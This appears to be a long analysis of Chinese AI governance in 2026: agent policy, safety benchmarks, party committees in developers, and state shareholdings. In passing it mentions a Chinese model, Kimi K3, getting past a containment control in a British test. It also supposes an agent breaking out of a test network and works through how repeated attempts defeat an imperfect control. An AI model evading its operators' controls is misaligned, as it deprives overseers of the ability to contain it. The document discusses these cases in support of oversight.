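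| Policy on AI agents | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | 8 May 2026 | Policy guidance | Loss of control as a risk; tools to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| Guideline on using agents | TC260 | 1 July 2026 | Voluntary | Secure deployment and operation |
| Mandatory agent standard | CAC, through TC260 | Ordered 27 June 2026 | Planned | Not yet written |
| Safety benchmark | Research centre under MIIT | Announced 13 July 2026 | In preparation | None among its six named dimensions |
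| Life-cycle safety standards | NDRC | Announced 3 November 2026 | Planned | Disclosure of risks, incidents and vulnerabilities |

The Cybersecurity Law has the highest rank in the table but requires the least of developers. People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* summarises the amendment as support for basic research, better ethics rules, closer risk monitoring and stronger safety oversight. These are mostly tasks for the government, and they set no standard that a developer could pass or fail. The clause does give ministries a firmer basis for writing their own rules. Until they write one on frontier risk, officials can punish a developer for a dangerous model only if the developer has broken some other provision.

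The ethics measures are more concrete, and they apply much earlier than a filing. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", and MIIT and its partners removed that exception. So in theory, a developer could have to justify a risky experiment before running it.

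In practice the committee is the company's own, though the company may pay an outside centre to do the review instead. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts, which the same centre can't carry out. The effect of these reviews depends largely on what the reviewers have to look for. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Electronics Standardization Institute have so far only announced plans to write standards for assessing ethical risk and for reviewers' skills. If those standards include dangerous-capability tests, the review requirement will be one of the few Chinese rules that can apply to a model before its release. A committee that knows mainly about privacy and discrimination will approve a project with dangerous capabilities without noticing them.

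### The May policy on agents

The policy of 8 May is the fullest official Chinese text on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), a translation with commentary, shows that much of the policy is about promoting agents in factories, hospitals, schools and courts. Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) translates an interview in which a CAC official names privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over behaviour as risks of agents. The official also presents the policy as a way to carry out the government's "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and similar products by 2027.

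The policy's eighth numbered point lists "loss of operational control" alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities. The authorities want research on security technology and on ways to test agents, and they will "explore" a system for evaluating agents' security. The policy doesn't define loss of control, so the term could refer to an agent that evades its operators or to one that crashes during a payment.

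In a passage on research and development tools, the policy calls for tools to spot abnormal behaviour, "enhancing capabilities to detect, intervene in, block, and recover from non-compliant agent behavior," in Sinocism's translation. The sentence does not specify who must do this, and it sets no deadline or minimum performance. It is better read as a goal for the industry and its government sponsors than as a duty that a court or regulator could enforce against DeepSeek. The Chinese wording is weaker than the Reuters story in The Standard, which reports that the policy obliges developers to improve these capabilities.

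Other passages come closer to rules for products. The policy distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, decisions that an agent may make with the user's permission, and decisions that it may make alone. Under the policy, users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say over them, and an agent should not exceed its authorisation. Such limits would help against an agent that uses forbidden means to complete a task. They would not stop a user who authorises a cyber attack, so the policy separately calls for measures against automated attacks and fraud.

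How strictly the state supervises an agent will depend mainly on where people use it. In sensitive sectors and key industries, CAC and the sector's regulator will decide which uses to allow, and can require filing, testing and product recalls under existing laws and standards. For entertainment and office work, the policy relies on companies assessing themselves, reporting information and following the rules of platforms and industry associations. The policy also supports mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security.

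Setting requirements by use is sensible for agents that make mistakes, because a mistake in a hospital usually does more harm than one in a spreadsheet. It works less well for frontier risk. A developer could put the same model into a diagnostic tool, which would face testing and recall, and into an office assistant, which would face a self-assessment. If the model can break into networks, it can do so from the office assistant too. A rule for frontier risk would have to account for what the model can do, whatever use it is sold for.

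Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider the more alarming American scenarios unrealistic because the scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that people can impose compute quotas, spending limits and access controls, and can switch the system off. Their argument for containment is reasonable, and a simple quota may prevent more harm than a detailed theory of a model's motives. But the argument holds only if the controls work on the model in question, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got past one of them in the British test. Regulators therefore have good reason to require containment tests, which the May policy does not do.

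### Two benchmarks under one ministry

On 13 July the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which works under MIIT, invited companies and experts to help build a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Examiners will combine automated stress tests with human review to look for false statements, data leaks and "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals.

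The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the content standard used for filings. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the centre is building a better tool for running the existing test. Jailbreak tests would help against misuse of all kinds, but the announced design includes no test of whether a model can carry out a cyber attack or escape from its operators.

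CAICT had gone further five months earlier, on 10 February, when it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark with new sections on frontier safety, particular industries and agents. The frontier section covers deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields and a model's awareness of itself. CAICT also works under MIIT, so the ministry already has a list of frontier tests it could use.

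It is less clear how often CAICT runs these tests. Its published results for 2025 covered only false statements and the security of coding models, a narrower range than in 2024. The first results of 2026 covered agents on phones and other devices, and many of those agents still had trouble refusing malicious tasks. AI Safety in China found that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. CAICT has also left model names out of its results, so developers don't lose customers over poor scores. Regulators could change that at once by asking for the named results in a filing.

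### The announcement of 3 November

Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, made the year's broadest promise of AI rules at a press conference on 3 November. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that NDRC is speeding up legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. It also wants safety standards and ethical guidance that cover AI systems from development to operation. Companies would get transition periods and detailed instructions. Particular industries would have sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules, to leave room for mistakes. Officials would review the rules regularly and change those that no longer fit.

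Wang also said that developers and operators must manage risk better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. This would fill an important gap, because none of the other measures in the table clearly requires companies to report an escape during testing. But the accounts of his remarks leave out details needed to make such a duty work, such as whether a company would report to the public or only to officials, how soon it would have to report, and what would happen if it didn't. Vulnerabilities may need to be kept secret for a time, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers.

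Wang's emphasis had changed since the summer. On 7 July, according to etnet's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%，「十五五」強化模型、算力等關鍵技術攻關* (2026), he promised faster legislation against data misuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks, and said AI should remain under human control. In November, according to Sina News (3 November 2026), he referred to several AI safety incidents around the world that year and called for countries to cooperate on vulnerability notices, warnings and responses. He also said a Chinese model had helped to deal with an international emergency, probably meaning Hugging Face's use of a Z.ai model to analyse the break-in it suffered in July.

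Safety was only part of the message. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported that the same press conference covered protection for workers displaced by AI, emotional dependence on AI, and plans to spread AI through mining, manufacturing, energy and medicine. Wang also wanted standards for those industries written faster, to make it easier for them to adopt AI. A ministry with both aims may well write safety standards, but it has an obvious reason to keep the cost of complying with them low.

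A law could settle some of this, though its timing is uncertain. In May, Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). A month earlier, two articles in state media had opposed a single AI law as too rigid for the technology. An unofficial proposal by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would have developers monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" throughout a model's life, including a technical loss of control that leads to catastrophe.

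Three weeks after Wang spoke, the State Administration for Market Regulation said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*. The agency named two common risks of generative AI, deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data.

### Proof, examiners and penalties

If the mandatory standard does require developers to keep agents under control, a policy manual would be weak evidence of compliance. Examiners would need logs of an agent's actions, a record of its permissions, and results from tests in which it could finish a task only by breaking a rule. They would also need to watch a drill in which the agent does something forbidden, and time how long the staff take to notice, stop the agent and repair the damage.

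The pass marks of the content standard would be a poor guide for such tests, because an agent can try again. If a control blocks 95 per cent of forbidden actions, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through, an agent that makes 14 attempts is more likely than not to succeed at least once. If the control blocks 99 per cent, that takes 69 attempts, which a fast agent might make in a few minutes. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent may repeat a method that has already failed or learn from each failure. The standard should therefore test whole tasks, give the agent time to keep trying, and require the control to stop the agent after its first few violations.

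China has institutions that could do this work. WG9's four vice-chairmen come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. All four have expertise in computer security, and their staff would write the tests and be the obvious people to run them. As with the filing test, the state would have to find other experts for biological risks. The May policy also encourages outside companies to test agents, but mainly so that users can compare products.

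Penalties are the weakest part of the present arrangement. A developer that ignores TC260's guideline or declines to join a benchmark breaks no rule. But under China's Standardization Law, companies may not sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard, so from 2028 the maker of an unsafe agent could lose access to the Chinese market. The recalls in the May policy could take effect sooner in sensitive sectors, if regulators there write the necessary rules. Either penalty would hurt a company that runs its agent as a service in China. A developer that publishes the weights and leaves others to build the agents might escape both, unless the drafters decide that the standard applies to the model too.

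## Party committees inside companies

A developer that publishes its weights may escape a standard for agents, but it still has employees in China who belong to the Communist Party. The party organises its members at work into branches, which in a large technology company come under a party committee. These bodies are inside the company while engineers train and test a model, months before CAC sees it. Whether they could make a developer more careful depends on how much say they have over managers and how well they understand models.

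### The legal basis

The party's constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with three or more full party members. The state's Company Law of 1993 also required companies to let party units operate and to give them the "necessary conditions", as Doyon's *Influence without Ownership* (2021) explains. A 2005 amendment made the units themselves compulsory, according to von Carnap's *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (2025). The current *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023), in force since July 2024, keeps these provisions in Article 18. A firm with no party members is not required to have a branch.

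In a state-owned firm, the party committee leads. The board must refer major questions to it before formally deciding them, and the chairman is normally also the party secretary. Article 33 of the party constitution lists the committee's duties. CCAS, an Indian research group, noted that the 2022 revision added leadership of women's associations and of united front work, which is the party's dealings with people outside the party.

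A committee in a private firm has no such general right to consider decisions first. Its task under the same article is to carry out party policy, see that the firm obeys the law, look after the staff's interests and help the business develop. So the committee of China Mobile, a state-owned company helping to draft the agent standard, could insist on discussing a risky model before the board approved it, while a committee at a private developer could only request such a discussion.

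The party has tried to narrow this difference. In September 2020 it issued guidelines that called for a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics" in private firms. Ye Qing, a vice-chairman of the official federation for private business, then said that firms should recognise the party's leading role in their charters, let the party organisation inspect and approve candidates for appointments before the board hears of them, and set up a party-led system to audit the firm and watch for "abnormal behavior" among employees. *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes the charter clauses as a requirement. Doyon makes the more careful claim that party guidelines don't bind a private company, but a clause in its own charter does. Some private firms began to amend their charters as early as 2017.

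### How common they are

Published figures on party organisations count different things.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.692 million, end of 2025 | Central Organisation Department of the party | Party organisations in enterprises of every kind |
| 1.6 million, by 2023 | von Carnap | Described as party cells in private companies |
| 48.3%, published 2021 | Doyon | Private firms in an official survey that had a party unit |
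| Over 92%, published 2021 | Doyon | The 500 largest private firms |
| Over 90% on average, near 100% in technology, published 2025 | von Carnap | Companies by sector, with no minimum size given |

The official total counts party organisations rather than companies, so a firm with 200 party branches is counted at least 200 times. It also includes state-owned firms. The figure of 1.6 million for private companies is probably the official total for all enterprises, mislabelled, because the two numbers are so close.

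The percentages differ mainly because of company size. Doyon attributes the low survey figure to small businesses that employ fewer than three party members. Large technology companies almost certainly employ at least three, and since 2018 companies listed on mainland exchanges have had to set up a party unit. But all these percentages measure only whether a branch exists, so one that meets a few times a year to study a speech counts as much as one whose secretary helps run the company.

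### What the committees do

Most of the party committees' work is routine. In early 2021 Doyon wrote that party units in private firms played a secondary role, recruiting members, holding study sessions, helping workers in difficulty, and organising training and social events. According to China Media Project's *Tech Firms Tilt Toward the Party* (2018), Tencent had more than 8,000 party members in 2018. Its headquarters had a wall chart of them and a monthly timetable for their political education.

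Committees also deal with party bodies outside the firm, and in some companies they have a role in compliance. At the telecoms company Huawei, the party committee doubles as the ethics and compliance committee. In 2018 the chief compliance officer of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, was also secretary of a party branch in Beijing. Both examples come from Johnson's *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (2023), the most detailed account of party organisations at Alibaba and ByteDance. Johnson relied on Chinese websites, party publications and company documents, and warns that nobody can independently verify their contents.

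ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok, formed a party branch in October 2014 and a party committee in April 2017, with branches in content review and operations, public affairs and technical support. A year later the authorities disciplined the company harshly over its content, and its founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly. The committee then held a study session on a speech about cyberspace by Xi Jinping, led by Zhang Fuping, the company's party secretary and editor-in-chief. Senior managers, including the founder, gave talks on subjects such as "spreading positive energy", a propaganda phrase for cheerful and loyal content. According to China Media Project, Zhang Fuping's main message was that the company must never let the internet spread harmful information and rumours.

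In 2020 CAC's Beijing office went further and got ByteDance to set up an "internet content security committee", in which party members acted as gatekeepers over editing, technology, products, marketing and other work. It also told the company to combine the jobs of party secretary, editor-in-chief and vice-president in one post. These arrangements gave party members a defined job in the business, which the study sessions had not. They also suggest that officials did not think the party committee was enough by itself, since it had existed for a year when the company got into trouble.

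Alibaba opened in 1999 and had a party branch a year later. By 2018 it had 7,000 party members in more than 200 branches, and a later count put the number of members above 16,000. A photograph of an internal chart from that year shows party units in subsidiaries, including Alibaba Cloud.

Party and company hierarchies don't always match. Alibaba's Beijing software subsidiary belongs to the group in Hangzhou, but the Zhongguancun Chaoyang Party work committee in Beijing controls its leadership appointments, disciplinary work and performance reviews, according to Johnson. He admits it is difficult to say what this means in practice.

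Alibaba's party secretary was Shao Xiaofeng, a former criminal investigator in the Hangzhou police who joined the company in 2005 and became one of its most senior executives. In a 2018 essay for a magazine published by the party's General Office, he wrote that party members held most of the key management positions and that the company should follow national plans closely.

### Control or protection

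Johnson sees these committees as instruments of control. He argues that the party shapes strategic decisions at Alibaba and ByteDance, and that neither is still a private company in any meaningful sense. For Alibaba, he relies heavily on an account by Shao, a party secretary who made his own job sound like that of chairman and chief executive combined. Shao was writing for a party magazine and had good reason to make party work sound important, and Johnson concedes that he may have exaggerated.

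Other evidence suggests that companies get something in return. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observed that many entrepreneurs found their success depended more on going along with party initiatives and less on the market. Von Carnap notes that party cells sometimes help a firm obtain state capital. Even Johnson writes that Alibaba needs the party-state's support to keep operating in grey areas such as finance. On this view, companies maintain large party organisations and accept their study sessions to protect their business.

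Alibaba's experience in 2020 fits neither reading well. Its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech that October. They then stopped the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, planned as the largest in history, with less than 48 hours' notice, and the market regulator opened an antitrust inquiry into Alibaba in December. If the party committee had controlled Alibaba's strategy, officials could have restrained the company more quietly. If the committee was there to give Alibaba political protection, it didn't prevent these actions.

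Committees seem to play a more modest role, carrying messages and smoothing relations, while regulators step in from outside when the stakes are high. The balance may have shifted since then. Doyon thought the 2020 guidelines would give party units a real role in personnel and management, but his evidence was the guidelines and Ye's explanation of them, which show what the party wanted. To find out whether that happened, researchers would need cases in which a committee and the managers disagreed, but companies don't publish the minutes that would reveal them.

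### The start-ups

Much less is known about party committees at companies that build only AI models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* describes other official ties at DeepSeek. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at an experts' forum held by the State Council, China's cabinet, and its Beijing arm was one of 30 main drafters of a plan for data security standards in 2023. The Company Law's provisions on party organisations apply to Z.ai because it is a joint-stock company. Its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, appears in the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026).

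A simple Chinese-language web search finds no party branch at DeepSeek or Z.ai. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the party publishes no central register of its units and companies rarely volunteer the information. Ant's 750-page prospectus from 2020 mentioned the party only once, in the title of a document listed in an appendix. The Hong Kong listings of Z.ai and MiniMax need not have revealed much more, and the 2018 rule for companies on mainland exchanges does not cover them. It is unclear whether MiniMax and Moonshot have party branches.

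It would still be surprising if all four had none. These companies recruit from universities, and about two in five of the people who joined the party in 2025 were students. If only one employee in 50 were a member, a firm of 200 would have about four, enough for a branch. But a branch of four engineers would have far less standing than the committee at Alibaba, and its secretary may well report to a manager at the firm.

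### What a committee could do about frontier risk

If party leaders decided that developers must contain their models during testing, they could use the party's organisation to tell every company with a branch quickly, without waiting for a law or a standard. The party uses this channel regularly. In 2025, party committees at county level and above gave full-time training to 4.987 million secretaries of local and workplace organisations, according to Xinhua's *党员10128.6万名 基层党组织543.1万个 中国共产党党员队伍稳步壮大 组织体系日趋严密* (2026).

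A party message about safety might be little more than a slogan by the time it reached a developer. A study session on loss of control would not teach anyone to build a secure test environment. It could still help an engineer who wants two more weeks of testing before a launch, because she could cite the party's wishes as well as her own worries.

A committee could also tie safety to managers' careers. Under the system Ye described, the party organisation would inspect a candidate before the board approved a promotion, and it could ask whether the candidate had ever launched a model without testing it. Managers who are party members also face party discipline, and if Shao was right, most of the important managers at Alibaba are members. The committee would have to be careful about what it punished, because managers would not report a model's escape from its test environment if every escape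 lost them a promotion.

A party committee could help most with reporting, because the filing system shows officials little of what happens during development. Suppose an agent breaks out of a test network, and the head of the project decides to keep it quiet until after the launch. Without needing a manager's approval, an engineer who belongs to the party could tell the branch secretary, who could tell the party body above the company.

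Employees can't bypass management by reporting a problem to the party secretary if the secretary is also a manager. At ByteDance, one person was meant to be party secretary, editor-in-chief and vice-president, so an employee reporting a problem to the party would have been reporting it to management. But a secretary with an executive job can order a test or delay a release, while an independent one can only complain. A company could let an executive carry out the party's safety instructions and give staff a contact outside the firm for reports.

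Technical knowledge is the harder problem. The party has many members who understand computers, including thousands at the large technology companies, but they don't necessarily run its committees. Shao came from the police and Zhang Fuping from editing. UDN's *陸委會報告：中共黨員年增101.5萬名 要求從嚴政治審查* (2026) reports that recruitment rules issued in 2026 call for stricter political vetting, which does not improve technical skill. A district party office that received the engineer's report might not be able to tell a serious escape from a badly configured server. It would need to pass the report to specialists, such as those at CNCERT, and it might hesitate to do so if the company were one of the district's largest taxpayers.

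The accounts by Doyon, Johnson and von Carnap contain no example of a committee that tested, delayed or reported a dangerous model. The lack of examples proves little, because all three were writing about corporate control and two of them wrote before Chinese models came close to the frontier. Johnson lists many jobs that Alibaba has done for the party-state, including cloud services for the police, help with collecting court debts and an app for studying Xi's ideas, but officials already knew how to specify these jobs.

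ByteDance's content committee is the closest precedent for a company committee on frontier risk. CAC's Beijing office could ask a developer to set up a similar committee with authority over internal testing and the release of weights, and could require it to include engineers from outside the product teams. The developer would not need a large party organisation for this, but officials would first have to tell the committee's members what to look for.

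## State funds and golden shares

In 2021, a year after CAC's Beijing office got ByteDance to set up its content committee, officials used company law to get a similar arrangement. A fund set up by CAC bought a stake in a ByteDance subsidiary, whose bylaws gave the fund's director the right to chair a "content safety committee".

A golden share is a small state stake with special rights attached. The known golden shares give officials power over content, but they are in subsidiaries that may not train any models. Most state money in AI companies is ordinary investment by pension funds, city governments and state-owned companies, which buy shares for profit or to build up an industry. These stakes are in companies that do train models, but they carry few rights, and no more than other investors get.

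### How a golden share works

In 2013 the party proposed golden shares, officially called "special management shares", for state media firms that were taking in private money. In 2016 the media regulator advised state bodies to ask for a stake of at least 1 per cent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times in January 2023. In 2017 CAC ordered internet news services to adopt the system, as Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024) recounts.

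The usual buyer is the China Internet Investment Fund, which CAC controls. It sets up a separate holding company for each target. The holding company buys about 1 per cent of a subsidiary that runs the target's business in China and gets a seat on the subsidiary's board. The subsidiary's articles of association also give the holding company special rights, without which the other shareholders could outvote it. The articles can include whatever rights the two sides agree on, so the rights need not be limited to content.

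Outsiders can rarely read these articles, and Chinese company records do not identify golden shares. Sayari, which sells corporate data, looks for clues such as a 1 per cent holding, a state owner further up the ownership chain and a new director with no history at the company.

Companies have some say in who holds the share. Tencent wanted a government body from Shenzhen, its home city, instead of the CAC fund, and the video site Bilibili wanted one from Shanghai. Kuaishou, another video company, sold its 1 per cent to Beijing's state broadcaster. Kuaishou said the broadcaster had no veto over its business, according to a Reuters report that Sayari cites.

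### ByteDance and Alibaba

The ByteDance case is the best documented, because the Financial Times saw the company's papers. In April 2021 the CAC fund and two other state groups paid 2 million yuan for 1 per cent of Beijing ByteDance Technology. That price valued the company behind two of China's most popular apps at only 200 million yuan, so the purchase cannot have been meant as a commercial investment. The buyers could nominate one of three directors, and chose Wu Shugang, who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary.

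Wu had a vote on business strategy, investment plans, mergers, the use of profits, and the choice and pay of the three top executives. The other two directors could outvote him on some of these matters. His powers over content were stronger. The company needed his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who is in effect its chief censor. He could chair the content safety committee or choose its chair, and he could call a board meeting at any time.

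All these rights apply to one Chinese subsidiary, since renamed Douyin Information Service. ByteDance told the Financial Times that the unit held the licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao, and had no input into the group's global operations. Sayari repeats press reports that CAC bought the stake to keep control of TikTok's algorithm when the Trump administration was trying to force a sale. The bylaws fit ByteDance's account better, since the powers they single out concern content in China.

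Neither The Irish Times nor Sayari identifies which ByteDance company employs the engineers who train its Doubao models. If it is not the subsidiary where Wu held a board seat, the seat gave him no formal say over training or release. If it is, he could raise concerns about a dangerous model with the board, but his veto would still cover only the editor-in-chief.

On 4 January 2023 a company under the CAC fund took 1 per cent of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, an Alibaba unit. Two people involved told the Financial Times that CAC wanted tighter control over content at the video site Youku and the browser company UCWeb. The unit appointed a new director, Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level CAC official. A director of Guangzhou Lujiao has no vote at Alibaba Cloud, the separate part of the group that develops the Qwen models. In October 2023 the CAC fund also bought into a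 Tencent subsidiary, Shenzhen Yayue Technology, but Sayari does not connect that subsidiary with model training.

CAC took its share in the ByteDance subsidiary that held the licences, so ByteDance could not easily move Douyin to another subsidiary without getting new ones. Training a model requires no licence, so an AI developer that disliked a state director could move the work to a sister company, unless the articles of association covered the whole group.

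### Who owns the start-ups

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) has the most detailed figures on the start-ups. WireScreen sells ownership data, so it gains when readers believe important shareholders are hard to find. It traced the holdings on 6 August 2026 and reports no golden share at any of the companies below. The table gives its figures, except for the DeepSeek founder's stake, which is a November estimate from ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*.

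| Developer | Founder or controlling group | Holdings traced to the state |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, about 67.4% (81.6% in August) | National AI fund, 0.28% in August; much more state money since, mostly without votes |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18 government bodies, 18.1% |
| Z.ai | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | Government bodies, 4.9%; Tsinghua University, 3.5% |
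| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 22.7% of shares in July; 72.1% of votes at listing in January | No figure given |

The Z.ai figures are the most reliable, because WireScreen took them from the company's listing prospectus. MiniMax's parent company is also listed, so its main shareholders are publicly disclosed. The largest outside shareholder is Alibaba, with 12.6 per cent. WireScreen calculated the DeepSeek and Moonshot figures by tracing who owns each shareholder. If a city owns a fifth of a fund that owns a tenth of a developer, this method gives the city a 2 per cent share of the developer.

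Such a figure measures who gains if the developer does well, but it can be a poor guide to who can influence its decisions. The fund's manager votes the whole 10 per cent, and the city, as a passive investor in the fund, normally votes none of it. At Moonshot, the 18 bodies range from the national social security fund, with 7.4 per cent, to a district office, with 0.1 per cent, and include the finance bureau of Shenzhen and the city government of Yangzhou. None of them appears on the company's own list of shareholders. They would have to work through several fund managers to act together, and nothing suggests they have tried.

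The state's presence was less hidden than WireScreen implies. Phoenix Technology's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) reported in July that a technology fund with "social security fund" in its name had become a direct shareholder of Moonshot. WireScreen's count of zero is correct because the fund is a partnership, not a government body, but the name would have given anyone who read the register a good idea of where the money came from.

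Yang's 51.8 per cent stake may already be out of date. On 22 September Moonshot's registered capital rose from about 2.24 million yuan to about 11.58 million, according to Jiemian News' *月之暗面增资至约1158万元，增幅约417%* (2026). The company was moving its ownership from abroad to China before its listing, as The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* reported. Investors who held shares through the foreign parent would then need shares in the Beijing company. Yang's stake shrank a great deal if those investors received most of the new capital, but did not change if all shareholders received it in proportion. The prospectus should show how it was divided.

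### DeepSeek's two rounds

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang himself. Tencent and the other commercial investors had to invest through a partnership that he manages. They get financial information and a preference in later rounds, but they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which paid 1 billion yuan directly into the company, received votes and can sell at any time, according to HK01's *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權*.

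CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, a newsletter analysis, concludes that anyone who does business with DeepSeek is really dealing with Liang and Beijing. The fund's 0.28 per cent is weak support for that conclusion. CIW also writes of an outside "seat", but its evidence concerns voting rights and does not show that the fund has a director. World Journal's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％* reports that Liang had all the votes in April, before any outside money arrived. He can still outvote the fund on anything unless its contract, which nobody has published, contains a special right. Officials behind the fund could contact Liang informally, and he would presumably listen, whether or not the fund owned a share.

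In November DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 615.5 billion. Its registered capital grew by 21.1 per cent, which would reduce a holding of 81.6 per cent to 67.4 per cent, almost exactly ITHome's estimate. Both figures depend on the same company register, so the match is stronger evidence that WireScreen's arithmetic is correct than that the register is accurate.

State-linked investors supplied 27 per cent of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, compared with 2 per cent in June, according to a breakdown by The Information cited in World Journal's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*. China Mobile and CITIC Securities invested 8 billion yuan each. At the new valuation, the state-linked investment in this round is worth a little under 5 per cent of the company.

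These investors got very little power for their money. DeepSeek did not tie voting rights to capital, with the national fund again the exception. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that investors had almost no room to negotiate and saw only limited information, and that some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the structure. Investors' main leverage was refusing to invest, but DeepSeek had more offers than it needed.

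### The state as a minority shareholder

In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) find that the state as investor seldom controls AI companies and normally influences them through board seats, golden shares and founders' political ties. The paper, which the European Corporate Governance Institute published, also covers the state as regulator and buyer.

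The two legal scholars used annual reports, company websites and government announcements to record state ownership, as of December 2024, in the 15 companies that the science ministry named as AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019. The average state stake was 6.17 per cent, and ten companies had none. The camera maker Hikvision accounts for nearly half of the combined stakes.

Their best evidence of influence comes from two companies. China Mobile bought a stake in iFlytek, a speech-technology company, and promised not to increase it without the controlling shareholders' consent. In return, iFlytek created a strategy committee, with at least one member nominated by China Mobile, to advise the board on long-term plans, large investments and research priorities. At the insurer Ping An, the chairman of a Shenzhen state investment company sits on a similar committee. Ping An reported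 that it adopted all of the members' suggestions in 2024, but did not say what they were.

The ownership figures have some weaknesses. They cover the listed parent company where there is one, so Alibaba and Tencent score zero, although the paper mentions the CAC fund's stakes in their subsidiaries. The state holds shares in three companies according to the text but five according to the table. The paper also calls Hikvision majority state-owned, although it puts the state's share at 41.6 per cent. More importantly for frontier risk, the ministry chose its champions before chatbots arrived, so the list omits DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and ByteDance.

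Cheng and Lim also claim that companies with state shareholders adjust their research and investment because they understand what officials expect. This is plausible, but Cheng and Lim do not test it, and they say they did not set out to measure outcomes. A test would compare similar companies with and without a state director. Liang and Yan keep nearly all or most of the votes. This fits the finding that the state does not control companies in which it holds shares, but it is little evidence of how much the state influences them.

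### What a safety-minded investor could ask for

An investor has most power before it pays. A state fund could hold back part of its money until a developer had run agreed tests for dangerous capabilities, or make the company promise to delay any model that failed them. This power is weak when other investors are waiting to buy, as in DeepSeek's November round. It may be too late to use it at Moonshot, which closed its last private round by October, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Hong Kong's exchange generally expects earlier investors' special rights to end when a company lists, so a promise to delay models might not survive the listing.

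Information rights would burden a developer less. China's Company Law lets shareholders of a company like DeepSeek read board resolutions and financial reports, and ask to see the accounts. An agent's escape from a test network would appear in those documents only if someone had reported it to the board. A contract with the investor could require the developer to report such incidents and its test results within days. The investor would then know about a model months before CAC received a filing on it.

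iFlytek's strategy committee offers a model for a safety committee. China Mobile is the obvious state company to propose one elsewhere. It invested in Moonshot in May and in DeepSeek in November, and it is helping to draft the mandatory standard for agents. But its shares in DeepSeek have no votes, and a committee that only advises can be ignored by a founder in a hurry.

A veto would be much stronger, and ByteDance's bylaws show how to write one. The clause could protect the head of safety testing from dismissal instead of the editor-in-chief. It could also require a state director's approval before the company used a new model internally or published its weights, two steps that the filing system doesn't cover. The share would have to be in the company that trains the models, and the director would need a different background from Wu's.

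Developers would have a serious objection to such a veto. Cheng and Lim suggest that Beijing keeps its holdings small partly so that companies look independent to foreign regulators and can expand abroad. A company that needed a Chinese official's approval for its releases would find it harder to win customers in Europe or America, even if the official had good reasons for each decision.

No state shareholder in China is known to have used any of these rights to reduce frontier risk. The contracts are private, so they could contain a safety condition that outsiders don't know about. But reporters learned about DeepSeek's voting terms, five-year lock-up and even its identity checks on investors, and mentioned no condition on testing.

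### What state funds want

State investors have become much more important to the industry as foreign ones have left. They took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018, according to PitchBook figures in JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026). Much of the money comes through government guidance funds, which invest public money in industries the state wants to develop. MIIT and the finance ministry created the national AI fund in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. In October 2026 an MIIT official said that the fund had backed a number of good projects. Sina News' *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) notes that he named none of them.

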